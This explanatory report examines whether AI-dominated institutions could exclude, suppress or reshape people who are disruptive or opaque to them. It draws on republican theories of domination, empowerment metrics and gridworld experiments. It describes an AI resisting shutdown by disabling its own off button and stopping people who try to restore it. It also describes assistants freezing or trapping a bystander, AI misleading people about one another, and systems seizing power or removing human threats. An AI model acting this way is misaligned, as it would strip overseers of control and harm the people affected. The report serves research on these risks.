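# Loss of human autonomy to advanced AI: could people who are disruptive or opaque to AI systems be excluded or suppressed?

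## The argument and its main terms

Researchers in AI safety and AI governance study the risk that humans will lose autonomy to advanced AI. Autonomy is a person's ability to form their own aims and act on them. The concern is an AI-dominated world, in which AI systems make or decisively shape most of the consequential economic, political and military decisions. People in such a world would keep their autonomy only as far as those systems allowed, and some might keep less than others. An institution run by AI could shut out a campaigner who wants to switch its systems off. It could also shut out a recluse with no digital records, only because it could not predict what the recluse would do.

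A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a system that acts to pursue goals with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents. It defines alignment as how far a system tends to act in line with people's intentions or values, where those people may be its developers, its users, one community or the whole of society. A bank's system could therefore be well aligned with the bank but poorly aligned with loan applicants. A superintelligence is an AI system that would far outperform people in almost every kind of intellectual work. Some versions of the argument assume superintelligence, but weaker systems could have similar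 effects if enough institutions relied on them.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems come to hold most decision-making power.
2. Some people, or all people, are costly to those systems, because they can interfere or because the systems cannot predict or verify them.
3. The cheapest response to that cost is to exclude, suppress or reshape those people.
4. Neither the systems' values, nor the law, nor the systems' own interests prevent that response.

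Therefore many people lose their autonomy.

This is a reconstruction. The parts come from writers who were mostly arguing about something else, and each part needs its own defence.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways AI systems could come to hold most decision-making power. Autonomous systems with undesirable goals might take it by winning people's trust, acquiring money and forming coalitions with people and other AI systems. They would not need to scheme, however, if companies, governments and armies handed decisions over to them. Competition could force organisations to do this, because one that pays people to check every AI decision may lose to one that does not.

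People can delegate work to AI systems without handing over power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Premise 1 is true only where these safeguards have stopped working. Experts disagree widely about how likely AI systems are to operate beyond anyone's control. Some call it implausible and others find it likely enough to matter, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report* by ASIS, an association of security professionals.

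In premise 2, a person is "costly" to a system if their presence makes it less likely to achieve its goals. A person is disruptive if their actions could hinder the system, whether or not they mean to, and opaque if the system cannot predict or verify their intentions or future behaviour. These traits can occur separately. A union that announces the date of its strike is disruptive but predictable, while a hermit may be completely opaque and harm no one.

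Premise 3 is a comparison of costs, and a little arithmetic shows what it turns on. Suppose a system puts the probability that a certain person will interfere at *p*, and the loss if they do at *L*. Leaving the person alone then has an expected cost of *pL*. Shutting them out costs *e* in enforcement and also forgoes *v*, the value of whatever they would have contributed. Exclusion pays only if

*e* + *v* < *pL*

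and only if nothing else, such as monitoring the person or insuring against the loss, is cheaper still. Take an invented *p* of 1 per cent and an *L* of 1 million dollars, so that *pL* is 10,000 dollars. The system gains by keeping someone whose contribution is worth 50,000 dollars to it. It may gain by shutting out someone whose work another AI system will do equally well for the same price, since *v* is then close to zero. Replacing people in their jobs thus makes it cheaper to exclude them later, even though the replacement by itself bars nobody from anything else. Opacity matters on the other side of the inequality: a system that cannot estimate *p* may have to assume a high one.

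Premise 4 is probably the most demanding, because any one of three safeguards, if reliable, would make it false. First, a system aligned with the people it affects would not exclude them merely because doing so was easy. Second, courts and legislatures could forbid the exclusion. Third, the systems might gain more by leaving people free, for instance if free people kept inventing things the systems could use.

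The word "many" in the conclusion also needs support. If only a few people hinder AI systems, the premises show only that a few people would lose their autonomy. Evidence for one premise does not count as evidence for the next, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out about arguments for AI catastrophe in general.

### Deliberate and structural versions

In the deliberate version of the argument, an AI system acts against people because doing so serves its own ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It is indifferent to people, but in many situations it would have reason to acquire resources without limit and to remove threats to itself and its goal. Bostrom adds in a footnote that human beings "might constitute potential threats". The system might cooperate with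 people for years, then stop once it expected that destroying them would let it calculate more digits. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the underlying claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means.

In the structural version of the argument, institutions run by AI exclude people in the ordinary course of their work, though no person or AI system aims at that result. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the example of a computer that turns down a loan application and a loan officer who tells the applicant that nothing can be done. The officer only announces the program's decision, and the applicant has nobody to appeal to. One refusal does little to reduce anyone's autonomy. But if lenders, landlords and employers all relied on the same scoring program, one low score would count against the applicant with all of them.

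*The Technology of Outrage* says that legal systems have learned since the eighteenth century to restrict and punish companies, but that society has no settled way to do the same to AI systems. This contrast is only partly convincing when people own and run a bank that uses AI, because a court can still fine the bank. It would be more convincing if AI systems ran both the bank and its regulator.

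Neither the deliberate nor the structural version of exclusion requires malice. They differ in whether an AI system chooses to exclude people as a means to an end. Testing the deliberate version requires studying what AI systems do when a person is an obstacle to their goals, while testing the structural version requires studies of areas such as lending and hiring. Giving AI systems better goals would help against deliberate exclusion but might do little about structural exclusion, because every program involved may already be doing what its owner asked.

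A government that knowingly uses AI to silence its opponents fits neither version, because people still hold the power. That danger is real, but it does not depend on premise 1.

### Five outcomes

"Losing out to AI" can mean several things, which the case of one imaginary translator helps to keep apart.

| Outcome | What it means | The translator |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | A person loses a role, and the influence it carried, because AI systems fill it instead | Publishers give her work to a language model |
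| Exclusion | A person has no access to jobs, services, deals or decisions | Automated marketplaces reject her account, so she cannot sell to anyone |
| Suppression | Someone or something actively prevents a person from acting, speaking or organising | A filter blocks the messages she sends to other translators about a protest |
| Reshaping | Pressure or persuasion changes a person's aims or conduct to suit the systems | Years of automated scores and rewards train her out of wanting to protest |
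| Extinction | Every human being dies | She dies with everyone else |

Displacement mainly helps explain how AI systems gain power. A displaced translator keeps most of her autonomy if she has savings, a vote and other work open to her. If she is excluded, that other work is closed to her too. Exclusion can happen just because nobody will deal with her, whereas suppression involves an active step against her. Reshaping may be the hardest to detect, since a thoroughly reshaped person could sincerely report that nothing stands in their way.

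A person can survive all of these outcomes except extinction. An AI system choosing the response that takes the fewest resources would often have reason to stop well short of killing, because a person with no accounts and no audience can hardly interfere with anything. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same distinction for humanity as a whole, separating extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic way of regaining it. They think disempowerment is possible even if people survive and prosper materially.

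Extinction is also harder to argue for. People live in scattered places and very different conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no group would adapt and survive. Someone who predicts a loss of autonomy doesn't have to explain that, but does have to explain why billions of living people would fail to win their influence back.

Bales (2024), as summarised in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), uses different terms. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to acquire desirable things. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Incapacitation is close to exclusion, and disenfranchisement is close to premise 1. Domination has a wider sense in republican political philosophy, where it means being subject to a power that could interfere in one's choices at will,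 whether or not it does. In that sense, the translator is dominated even while her account stays open if a system could close it at any moment and she could do nothing about it.

### Humanity as a whole and particular people

Premise 2 is about "some people, or all people", and the two readings raise different worries. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is about humanity as a whole, which could gradually lose influence as AI replaces human labour and thought. On that reading, all people are a burden to AI systems, and those who cooperate are no safer than those who disrupt.

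The other reading concerns particular individuals and groups. An AI-dominated world might be comfortable for the predictable majority but exclude a minority who are disruptive or opaque to its systems. Such a world could be quite stable, because most people would have little reason to object. Laws that protect what the majority cares about might survive without helping the people who are excluded.

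A threat to particular people can also be an early stage of a threat to everyone. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) applies this idea to jobs. Digital artists were among the first to face competition from AI, and other artists, who kept hearing about the deficiencies of AI art, decided to wait and see. Those who would be affected later underestimated the threat, so they gave little material support to those already losing their livelihoods. The case is more about solidarity than full exclusion, since the artists could still vote, go to court and protest. But it suggests one way resistance could fail even if most people would eventually have reason to resist.

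### Where the argument comes from

The deliberate version comes from the passage about pi. Bostrom repeated it in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, and it underlies the familiar idea that an AI might come to treat people as a threat or a nuisance. Bostrom was writing about a superintelligence causing catastrophe for the whole human species. The same reason for acting against people applies in the argument about autonomy, though a system with that reason might do something milder than kill them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the reason is as general as Bostrom supposed. An AI whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would defeat its purpose by stopping to hoard resources, and Gallow concludes that the logic of means and ends supports the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

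Bostrom says much less about opacity in the same paper. He writes that an agent may miss out on beneficial deals if potential partners cannot trust it, and that agents able to show one another their goals could use this ability to enforce agreements. He does not discuss what would happen to people, who cannot show their goals in this way.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 existing classifications, includes the broader worry about autonomy as one of its 24 categories, "loss of human agency and autonomy". The category covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems, and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. As a result, people could feel disempowered, become unable to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled". A longer description of the category mentions organisations that hand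 control to AI to stay competitive, automated decisions that are opaque and hard to challenge, and widespread job displacement.

That description is close to the structural version of the argument, but it does not include suppression. Slattery and colleagues put automated censorship in a category for malicious human actors, the denial of essential services under the concentration of power, and AI systems that resist shutdown under conflicts between AI goals and human ones. They were sorting risks, so they did not need to connect these into one chain. They also classified the risks by intent, counting any expected outcome of pursuing a goal as intentional, and found 35 per cent intentional and 35 per cent unintentional. Because the count includes human intentions as well as those of AI systems, it gives little basis for judging which version of the argument is more plausible.

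Researchers have since used the category for very different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes one anonymous respondent who put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 per cent under business as usual, partly because of gradual disempowerment. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what the world's largest companies say about AI risks, uses the same heading for Salesforce's warning that its AI might send emails a sales manager had not approved. Because the category covers both, it is a poor guide to how many people expect anyone to be excluded or suppressed.

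## What autonomy is and how its loss can be measured

Autonomy includes both forming one's own aims and acting on them, so a person can lose it in two ways. A prisoner may form aims freely but be unable to act on them. Someone whose wants come from years of skilled manipulation may get everything they want without having formed those wants themselves. People often confuse autonomy with welfare, having many options or freedom from interference, because they usually occur together. In an AI-dominated world, a person could have some of these without the others.

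### Welfare, options and interference

Welfare is how well a person's life goes. If an AI system picked a job, a home and a doctor for everyone in a town, and picked so well that the residents grew healthier and richer, their welfare would rise but they would lose much of their autonomy. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), which measures benefit by what people are really free to do and be, makes a similar distinction. It argues that in relationships of domination, the main concern is whether one party has legitimate influence over the other's choices, and how the benefits are divided matters less. One of its examples is the deliberate spread of misinformation during a political campaign, which could wrong voters even if they lose no money.

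Counting a person's options also isn't enough to measure autonomy, because some options matter much more than others. A streaming service that adds ten thousand films hardly changes what its subscribers can do with their lives, whereas taking away the single option of leaving an employer could change a great deal.

Freedom from interference is closer to autonomy. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called it negative liberty, meaning that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. This definition leaves out the power to interfere when it isn't being used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard example of a slave whose kindly master mostly leaves him alone. Over the years the slave learns to read the master's moods, stays on his good side and suffers less and less interference. On Berlin's definition he has become freer, although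 the master can still whip him whenever he likes.

Republican political philosophers (unrelated to the American party) hold that freedom is the absence of domination, including domination by someone who never interferes. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues for bringing this idea into the ethics of AI and holds that freedom requires more than going about life unimpeded.

Domination and loss of autonomy are different. The slave in the example may form aims and act on some of them today, but he cannot count on doing so tomorrow, and he will probably drop any aim that might annoy his master. People can also lose autonomy without being dominated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical community whose rules are never arbitrary but regulate life down to the tiniest detail, so its members have little choice even though they have no master.

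### Pettit's three conditions

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the standard definition of domination in 1997. It has three conditions, and A dominates B as far as all of them hold:

1. A is able to interfere with B.
2. A's power to do so is arbitrary.
3. The interference would affect at least some of the choices open to B.

The imaginary translator sells her work through automated marketplaces. Their systems can close her account, so they have the capacity to interfere. She can choose to sell translations as long as there are buyers. Whether she is dominated therefore depends on the second condition.

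The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two accounts of what makes power non-arbitrary. On the procedural account, effective rules that everyone concerned knows about must reliably control it. On the democratic account, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her a drink, he interferes with her, but on her instructions. Arbitrary power can be predictable, since a master whose slave can predict him perfectly is still a master. It also differs somewhat from discretionary power. The US Federal Reserve has a lot of discretion, but it answers for goals that Congress has set.

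The two accounts could lead to different conclusions about an institution run by AI. Suppose the marketplace publishes its rules, applies them without exception and never lets sellers change them. The translator may then be free of domination on the procedural account, but she lacks the kind of control Andrea has over Bob.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, restate the definition to say that a person is free in a choice to the extent that no individual or organised group has the uncontrolled ability to interfere in it voluntarily. This wording matters for the structural version of the argument, in which people lose out although nobody intends it. Laws, customs and markets dominate people only in a derived sense, by giving someone such an ability. A credit-scoring program that chooses nothing would not itself dominate anyone, though the bank that owns it could.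 An AI system that pursued goals and chose its means would more plausibly count as dominating people itself.

### Minsky's pets

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, on what would happen once computers took control. People would survive at their sufferance, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers who worry about such a future have tried to work out how to make a superintelligence friendly, so that it would look after human interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that friendliness would not be enough. The argument has five steps, adapted here from a reconstruction by Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*:

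1. People should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free while something dominates them.
3. A superintelligence would be able to interfere in people's choices.
4. People could not control that ability, even if the superintelligence were friendly, so its power would be arbitrary.
5. A friendly superintelligence would therefore dominate people, and they should not want one to exist.

Few people would deny step 1 outright, though Luck qualifies it. Step 2 is Pettit's definition, so anyone who thinks freedom is just non-interference will reject it. Step 3 is an assumption Sparrow takes from the literature on superintelligence, where writers generally expect that such a system could defeat human attempts to limit its power. Sparrow admits finding it hard to form an opinion on whether anyone will build one. A weaker system could also satisfy step 3 if it ran every bank and every police force.

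Most of the dispute is about step 4. Suppose an AI system could take over anyone's money, movements and messages, but is so benevolent that it never does. Everyone is then perfectly free by Berlin's definition, because nobody is interfered with. Pettit would say they are all dominated, because the system has the power to interfere even if it never uses it.

Sparrow adds that the power would have effects even if the AI system never used it. Under Pettit's "eyeball test" for domination, free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. People under a superintelligence would have good reason to defer to it, much as cats and dogs work to please the people who feed them. They would also find it harder to make plans while worrying about how it might respond. If Sparrow is right, some people who would otherwise have become disruptive would never try, so nobody would need to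 exclude or suppress them. But people who did not know that the system could interfere would not change their behaviour, though Pettit's conditions would still apply to them.

### Guaranteed friendliness

If the system's designers could guarantee that it would never try to harm anyone, it would be hard to say what people had lost. Some critics of republicanism think "non-domination" is only an obscure term for security from interference, which a perfect guarantee would fully provide.

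Sparrow concedes that the case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but still holds that people would be unfree, because the machine could act against them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for the machine ever to want to act against them. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and suggests that a system with desires fixed in this way might not count as an agent. Fixing its desires would also be dangerous, because the machine's idea of human interests could drift away from what people want, with no way to correct it.

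The point about agency is weak. As Luck points out, most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody concludes that they are not agents. The worry about correction is stronger, because it concerns who controls the guarantee of people's safety. If nobody could inspect and revise the machine's goals, that guarantee would depend entirely on the machine's character instead of partly on people's own power. Lovett and Pettit agree with Sparrow that self-restraint, however virtuous, does not remove domination, because a person needs protection that would hold even if the powerful party changed its mind.

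The same distinction affects what designers should aim for. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on the human power to override AI systems, borrows Pettit's contrast between people who happen to avoid interference because the powerful like them and people who are more or less invulnerable to it. An AI system aligned only with human welfare would treat these two situations as equally good. The paper also notes that a person who can switch an AI system off at any moment, for any reason, has arbitrary power over it. Republicans would have to object to that as well if AI systems were the kind of thing that domination can wrong.

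### States that are stronger than their citizens

Almost everyone lives under a state that could overpower them, yet republican theorists think citizens can be free, so people might also be free under a powerful AI system. Sparrow answers that a government must listen to reasons and also face some check if it fails to convince its citizens. The ultimate check is their capacity to overthrow it, and they would have no such capacity against a superintelligence.

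In Lovett and Pettit's account of this check, citizens ordinarily control a democratic government through elections, campaigns and courts, and can fall back on resisting together if it turns on democracy. However many people are discontented, they can do this only if they know that others share their wish to resist, know that the others know it too, and have some obvious way of acting together. These conditions may fail where the authorities intimidate people, or where people no longer care. They could also fail if an AI system filtered messages between citizens, because each citizen might then believe they were alone.

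Collective control may do little to protect an unpopular minority. Lovett and Pettit describe a black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. All the other customers are white, and each knows that the others would help to throw the newcomer out. The white customers dominate the newcomer even if they just sit and drink their coffee. People as a whole could likewise keep control of an AI system and use it, or let it act, against anyone they found disruptive or strange. Sparrow treats humanity as a single party in relation to AI, so the argument does not cover this case.

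*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt the comparison with states. Democracies hand power to expert bodies such as central banks and constitutional courts, but legislatures can monitor those bodies, judge their performance and take the power back. People can contest a decision only if they can tell when it is arbitrary, and they may be unable to tell if the decision-maker is permanently far more capable than they are. Rost tests an imagined superintelligent authority with a limited mandate against six requirements of good government and finds that it fails four. Better institutions might repair two of the failures, but Rost thinks the failure to prevent domination needs new political theory. The argument concerns an extreme case, and many AI systems that people can audit and replace are much more like a central bank.

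### Domination for good reasons

Luck challenges the first step of the argument. If Sparrow's reasoning is sound, it applies equally to God, who would be at least as powerful as any machine and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who would like a good God to exist must therefore reject some part of it. Luck suggests giving up the idea that people should want as much freedom as possible. In one thought experiment, a decadent future humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. An AI system that could never act against human interests would have to allow the attacks, while a system without that restriction would intervene. Luck prefers the future in which the AI intervenes and concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which allows for a ruler who interferes only when it is right to do so.

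Parents are a more familiar case. They have a good deal of uncontrolled power over their children, and few people would abolish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues in response that a relationship can be valuable as a whole without every part of it being valuable. Children's rights were an improvement because they reduced parents' arbitrary power. By that reasoning, Luck has shown that some domination may be worth accepting, but the loss of freedom is still a loss. Luck admits that freedom would shrink under a friendly superintelligence, and is not confident that it would be the right kind of ruler. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, call the proposal highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if they do not.

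In an essay on the University of Cambridge's website, the philosophers Price and Vold describe what life under such a ruler might be like. They argue that because people treat one another badly, a powerful AI system that copied human conduct would be dangerous. To be safe, it would need to be ethically better than people. But a machine that kept to higher standards might also hold people to them, for example by stopping them from favouring members of their own group. Price and Vold ask whether anyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo", perhaps without noticing the limits on their freedom.

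Price and Vold do not treat every such restriction as a loss. Their examples of progress include ending the freedom to keep slaves, to put children to work in factories and to smoke in restaurants. They also give a smaller example that is close to present practice. An AI system that allocates resources in a health service might be fairer and more efficient than people, but senior doctors would lose some of the discretion they now have.

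In Pettit's terms, a smoking ban need not involve domination, because smokers can argue against it, vote against it and perhaps get it repealed. The same ban imposed by an AI system that nobody could overrule would be an exercise of arbitrary power, even if the system's moral reasoning were flawless. The moral zoo is also a problem for the idea that alignment would protect disruptive people. A system with excellent values might still restrain someone who campaigned to have it switched off, if it sincerely expected the shutdown to do great harm. Whether excellent values would include respecting people's right to make such mistakes is a moral question, and Price and Vold point out that people are confused and divided about their own ideals.

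### Measuring a person's influence in bits

Pettit's conditions give no number that researchers could track over time or train an AI system to protect. The computer scientist Alexander Klyubin and two colleagues proposed one in 2005 under the name "empowerment". It measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Written *E*, it is

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S′*)

where *A* is the person's action, *S′* is the next state of the world, and the maximum is over all the ways the person could divide their choices among the available actions. The quantity *I* is the mutual information between action and next state. To calculate it, take an observer's uncertainty about the next state and subtract the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew which action the person had taken. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers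 are equally likely.

A lift has four buttons for four floors. If a passenger presses each button equally often, an observer faces four equally likely outcomes, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning which button she pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If an AI system that manages the building then closes two floors and redirects their buttons to the other two, only two outcomes remain and her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

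Suppose instead that all four floors stay open, but half the time the system ignores the button and picks one of the four floors at random. The passenger gets the floor she wanted with probability 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/4) = 5/8, and each of the other three with probability 1/8. Even an observer who knows which button she pressed is left with

(5/8) log₂ (8/5) + 3 × (1/8) log₂ 8 ≈ 1.55 bits

of uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 − 1.55 ≈ 0.45 bits. She still reaches the right floor more than 60 per cent of the time, but she has less than half the empowerment she had with two floors closed. By this measure, unreliable control over many outcomes can be worth less than reliable control over a few.

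Now suppose that the system obeys every button but could close all four floors at any time. The passenger still scores 2 bits, because the formula counts only what happens after each action. Even if the system overrode her at random on one trip in a hundred, she would score about 1.92 bits. Empowerment therefore does not measure the domination that worries Sparrow, and people who were well looked after but dominated might score quite highly.

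The formula also leaves out how much each destination matters, giving the floor with the hospital the same weight as the floor with the broom cupboard. It doesn't distinguish between causes, so a faulty motor and a hostile AI system lower the score equally if they misdirect the lift equally often. Nor does it measure AI influence over people's aims, since a system that persuaded the passenger to want only the third floor would leave her empowerment unchanged.

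Researchers have nevertheless found empowerment useful, partly because they can measure it without knowing what anyone wants. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies it to AI systems, to judge an agent's capabilities without setting it a particular goal.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Some researchers have proposed training AI assistants to increase the empowerment of the people they serve. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) examines how this would affect everyone else. It gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms. The assistant helps the manager and has no goal of hindering the rest of the office, but it makes it increasingly hard for them to meet.

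The researchers tested the idea in simulated five-by-five grids containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal square, and a new goal appears elsewhere whenever they succeed. The assistant learns by trial and error to help the user. In one version its reward is the user's empowerment, and in the other it works out the user's goal and helps the user reach it. The bystander's empowerment never enters the reward. By the researchers' definition, the assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over the whole run is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

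They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for helping with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

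The difference between the rewards is too large to be chance for the two stronger assistants, but it could be chance for the two weaker ones. With the empowerment reward, the most capable assistant did the least harm, so more capable assistants did not always do more harm.

In the layouts where Yang and colleagues found the worst losses, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner, because moving the box would never have helped the user. The assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when it tried to move near the user. The researchers suggest that an assistant rewarded for reaching the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as noise, which freezing removed. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so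 there was less to gain from freezing it.

The experiment reproduces on a small scale the treatment that writers on this subject fear for disruptive people. The bystander meant no harm, but its movements could get in the way of the assistant's goal, and the assistant suppressed them when it could. The experiment gives little evidence of how often this would happen outside a grid. The simulated people followed fixed rules and never adapted or complained, and no court or employer could intervene. The assistant was also compared with one that acted at random, and a comparison with one that stood still might have given different rates.

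Yang and colleagues measured "effective" empowerment, which differs slightly from the formula above because it uses the mutual information for the way a person actually behaves instead of the maximum. A lift passenger who always pressed the same button would score zero on this version even if all the buttons worked. To estimate it, the researchers gave every action equal weight and assumed that all other characters moved at random. Their estimate therefore reflects the position an assistant has put the bystander in, but not what the assistant is about to do.

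In a preliminary trial, the assistant was then rewarded for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The original empowerment reward had disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 new layouts. The joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Somebody would have to decide how much weight each person deserves, and with a simple sum, a large enough gain for one person can always offset another's loss.

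### Human power as an AI system's goal

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that limits such trades. The AI system would aim to increase human power, which they define as the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, without needing to know which goals people have. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from explicit axioms.

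Both versions begin with one person. For every goal that the person might have, the system estimates the probability *C* that they would achieve it if they tried, allowing for human error and for what other people are likely to do. With the setting that the 2025 experiment used, it squares these probabilities and adds them up:

*X* = *C*₁² + *C*₂² + *C*₃² + …

The total *X* is roughly the number of goals the person can reliably achieve, and their power is log₂ *X* bits. Squaring each probability gives more weight to reliable outcomes. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has *X* = 2 and 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results, has *X* = 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and 0 bits of power.

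Allowing for error also means that more options are not always better. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham prove that there is a best number of options for a person who chooses imperfectly, beyond which the harm from mistakes outweighs the value of the extra choice. An AI system that maximised Klyubin's empowerment would keep adding options beyond that number.

The next step combines people. In its simplest form the group's score rises as the sum

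1/*X*₁ + 1/*X*₂ + 1/*X*₃ + …

falls. People with little power dominate this sum, so the system gains most by helping them. Take two people with two options each. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Taking away one person's last choice makes their term 1/1, and the sum is then above 1 however many options the other person receives. No gain to the second person can justify what happened to the first.

That protection weakens as the group grows. With three people who have two options each, the sum is 1.5. If the system takes away one person's choice and gives the other two people five options each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, which counts as an improvement. The 2026 paper includes a setting, *ξ*, that makes the objective more averse to inequality. It proves that the objective protects a person's last bit from being traded for gains to *k* others who have one bit each if *k* is at most 2^*ξ*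 − 1. The simple form has *ξ* = 1, so it protects against only one other person. Protection against a million others would take a *ξ* of about 20. The value of *ξ* could therefore affect what happens to one excluded person when an AI system serves a comfortable majority.

A final step adds up the scores over time, giving less weight to the distant future and discouraging the system from sacrificing people's power now for more power later.

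The 2025 version also comes closer than Klyubin's measure to the republican idea of freedom. When the system predicts how a person will behave, it assumes that the person expects the worst action the system has not bindingly promised to avoid. If a system could send the lift passenger anywhere and has promised nothing, the modelled passenger sees no reason to prefer any button and presses one at random. She has a 1/4 chance of reaching each floor she might want, *X* is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, and her power is −2 bits. If the system binds itself to obey the buttons, a passenger who makes no mistakes has 2 bits. The system therefore has a reason to give up arbitrary power. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to create that incentive, not because it is realistic. The approach works only if the promise is binding, because a superintelligence that could break its promises would still have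 the power Sparrow objects to.

The evidence so far is slight. The 2025 paper reports one experiment in a small grid with one robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Because the grid held only one person, the experiment could not test how the objective shares power among people. The 2026 paper proves results about simple models and leaves experiments to a companion paper. Both papers call for independent attempts to break the approach, and both warn that a system might adopt convenient but false beliefs about the world or run into difficulties over who counts as human.

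Heitzig and Potham also expect some behaviour that people might not welcome. A system with this objective might mislead people about one another's intentions if accurate beliefs would leave them with less power. It would usually let people pause it, unless it predicted that a pause would take too much power away from those who relied on it. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, on the grounds that people would be permanently worse off without its help. A person who tried to restore that button would be disruptive in this report's sense, and the system's objective of supporting human power would give it a reason to stop them.

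## How people could lose their place in economies and governments

An AI system can restrict people on a large scale only if it already controls much of what they depend on. Under Premise 1, AI systems will gain that control. Most older writing on the subject describes a sudden takeover, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose control through gradual disempowerment, in which organisations replace them with AI one role at a time. In this scenario, human influence shrinks even if each AI system does roughly what its owner asked.

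The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly.
2. Two things keep them doing so. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company. They also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people healthy, trained and reasonably willing.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking instead, people lose both kinds of influence.
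4. Some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those outcomes more effectively than people did.
5. A loss of influence in one area makes it easier to lose influence in the others.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence of economies and states on people may matter more than votes and boycotts, which are easier to see. They also point out that nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without this dependence. There is therefore no direct test of what would happen, and the argument relies on history and on a few places where the dependence is unusually weak.

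### What institutions need people for

People account for most of the supply and demand in a modern economy. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. A café has coffee to sell because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and its customers can afford the coffee because they earn wages too. If AI did nearly all the work, most wages would stop and companies would produce for whoever still had money. AI systems might also choose a company's suppliers and staff, and any bias towards machine-written applications would then put people at a disadvantage.

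Cultures need people as audiences and believers. An ideology that ruined everyone who adopted it used to die out with its followers, which limited the harm it could do. That limit would disappear if AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated. As an early example of an idea that machines copy easily, Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a volatile and manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in 2023. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people spread the story because it interested them, so the example is evidence that machines can pass on a cultural pattern, but not that a pattern can thrive without a human audience.

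States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has reason to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education, and democracy followed about two generations later.

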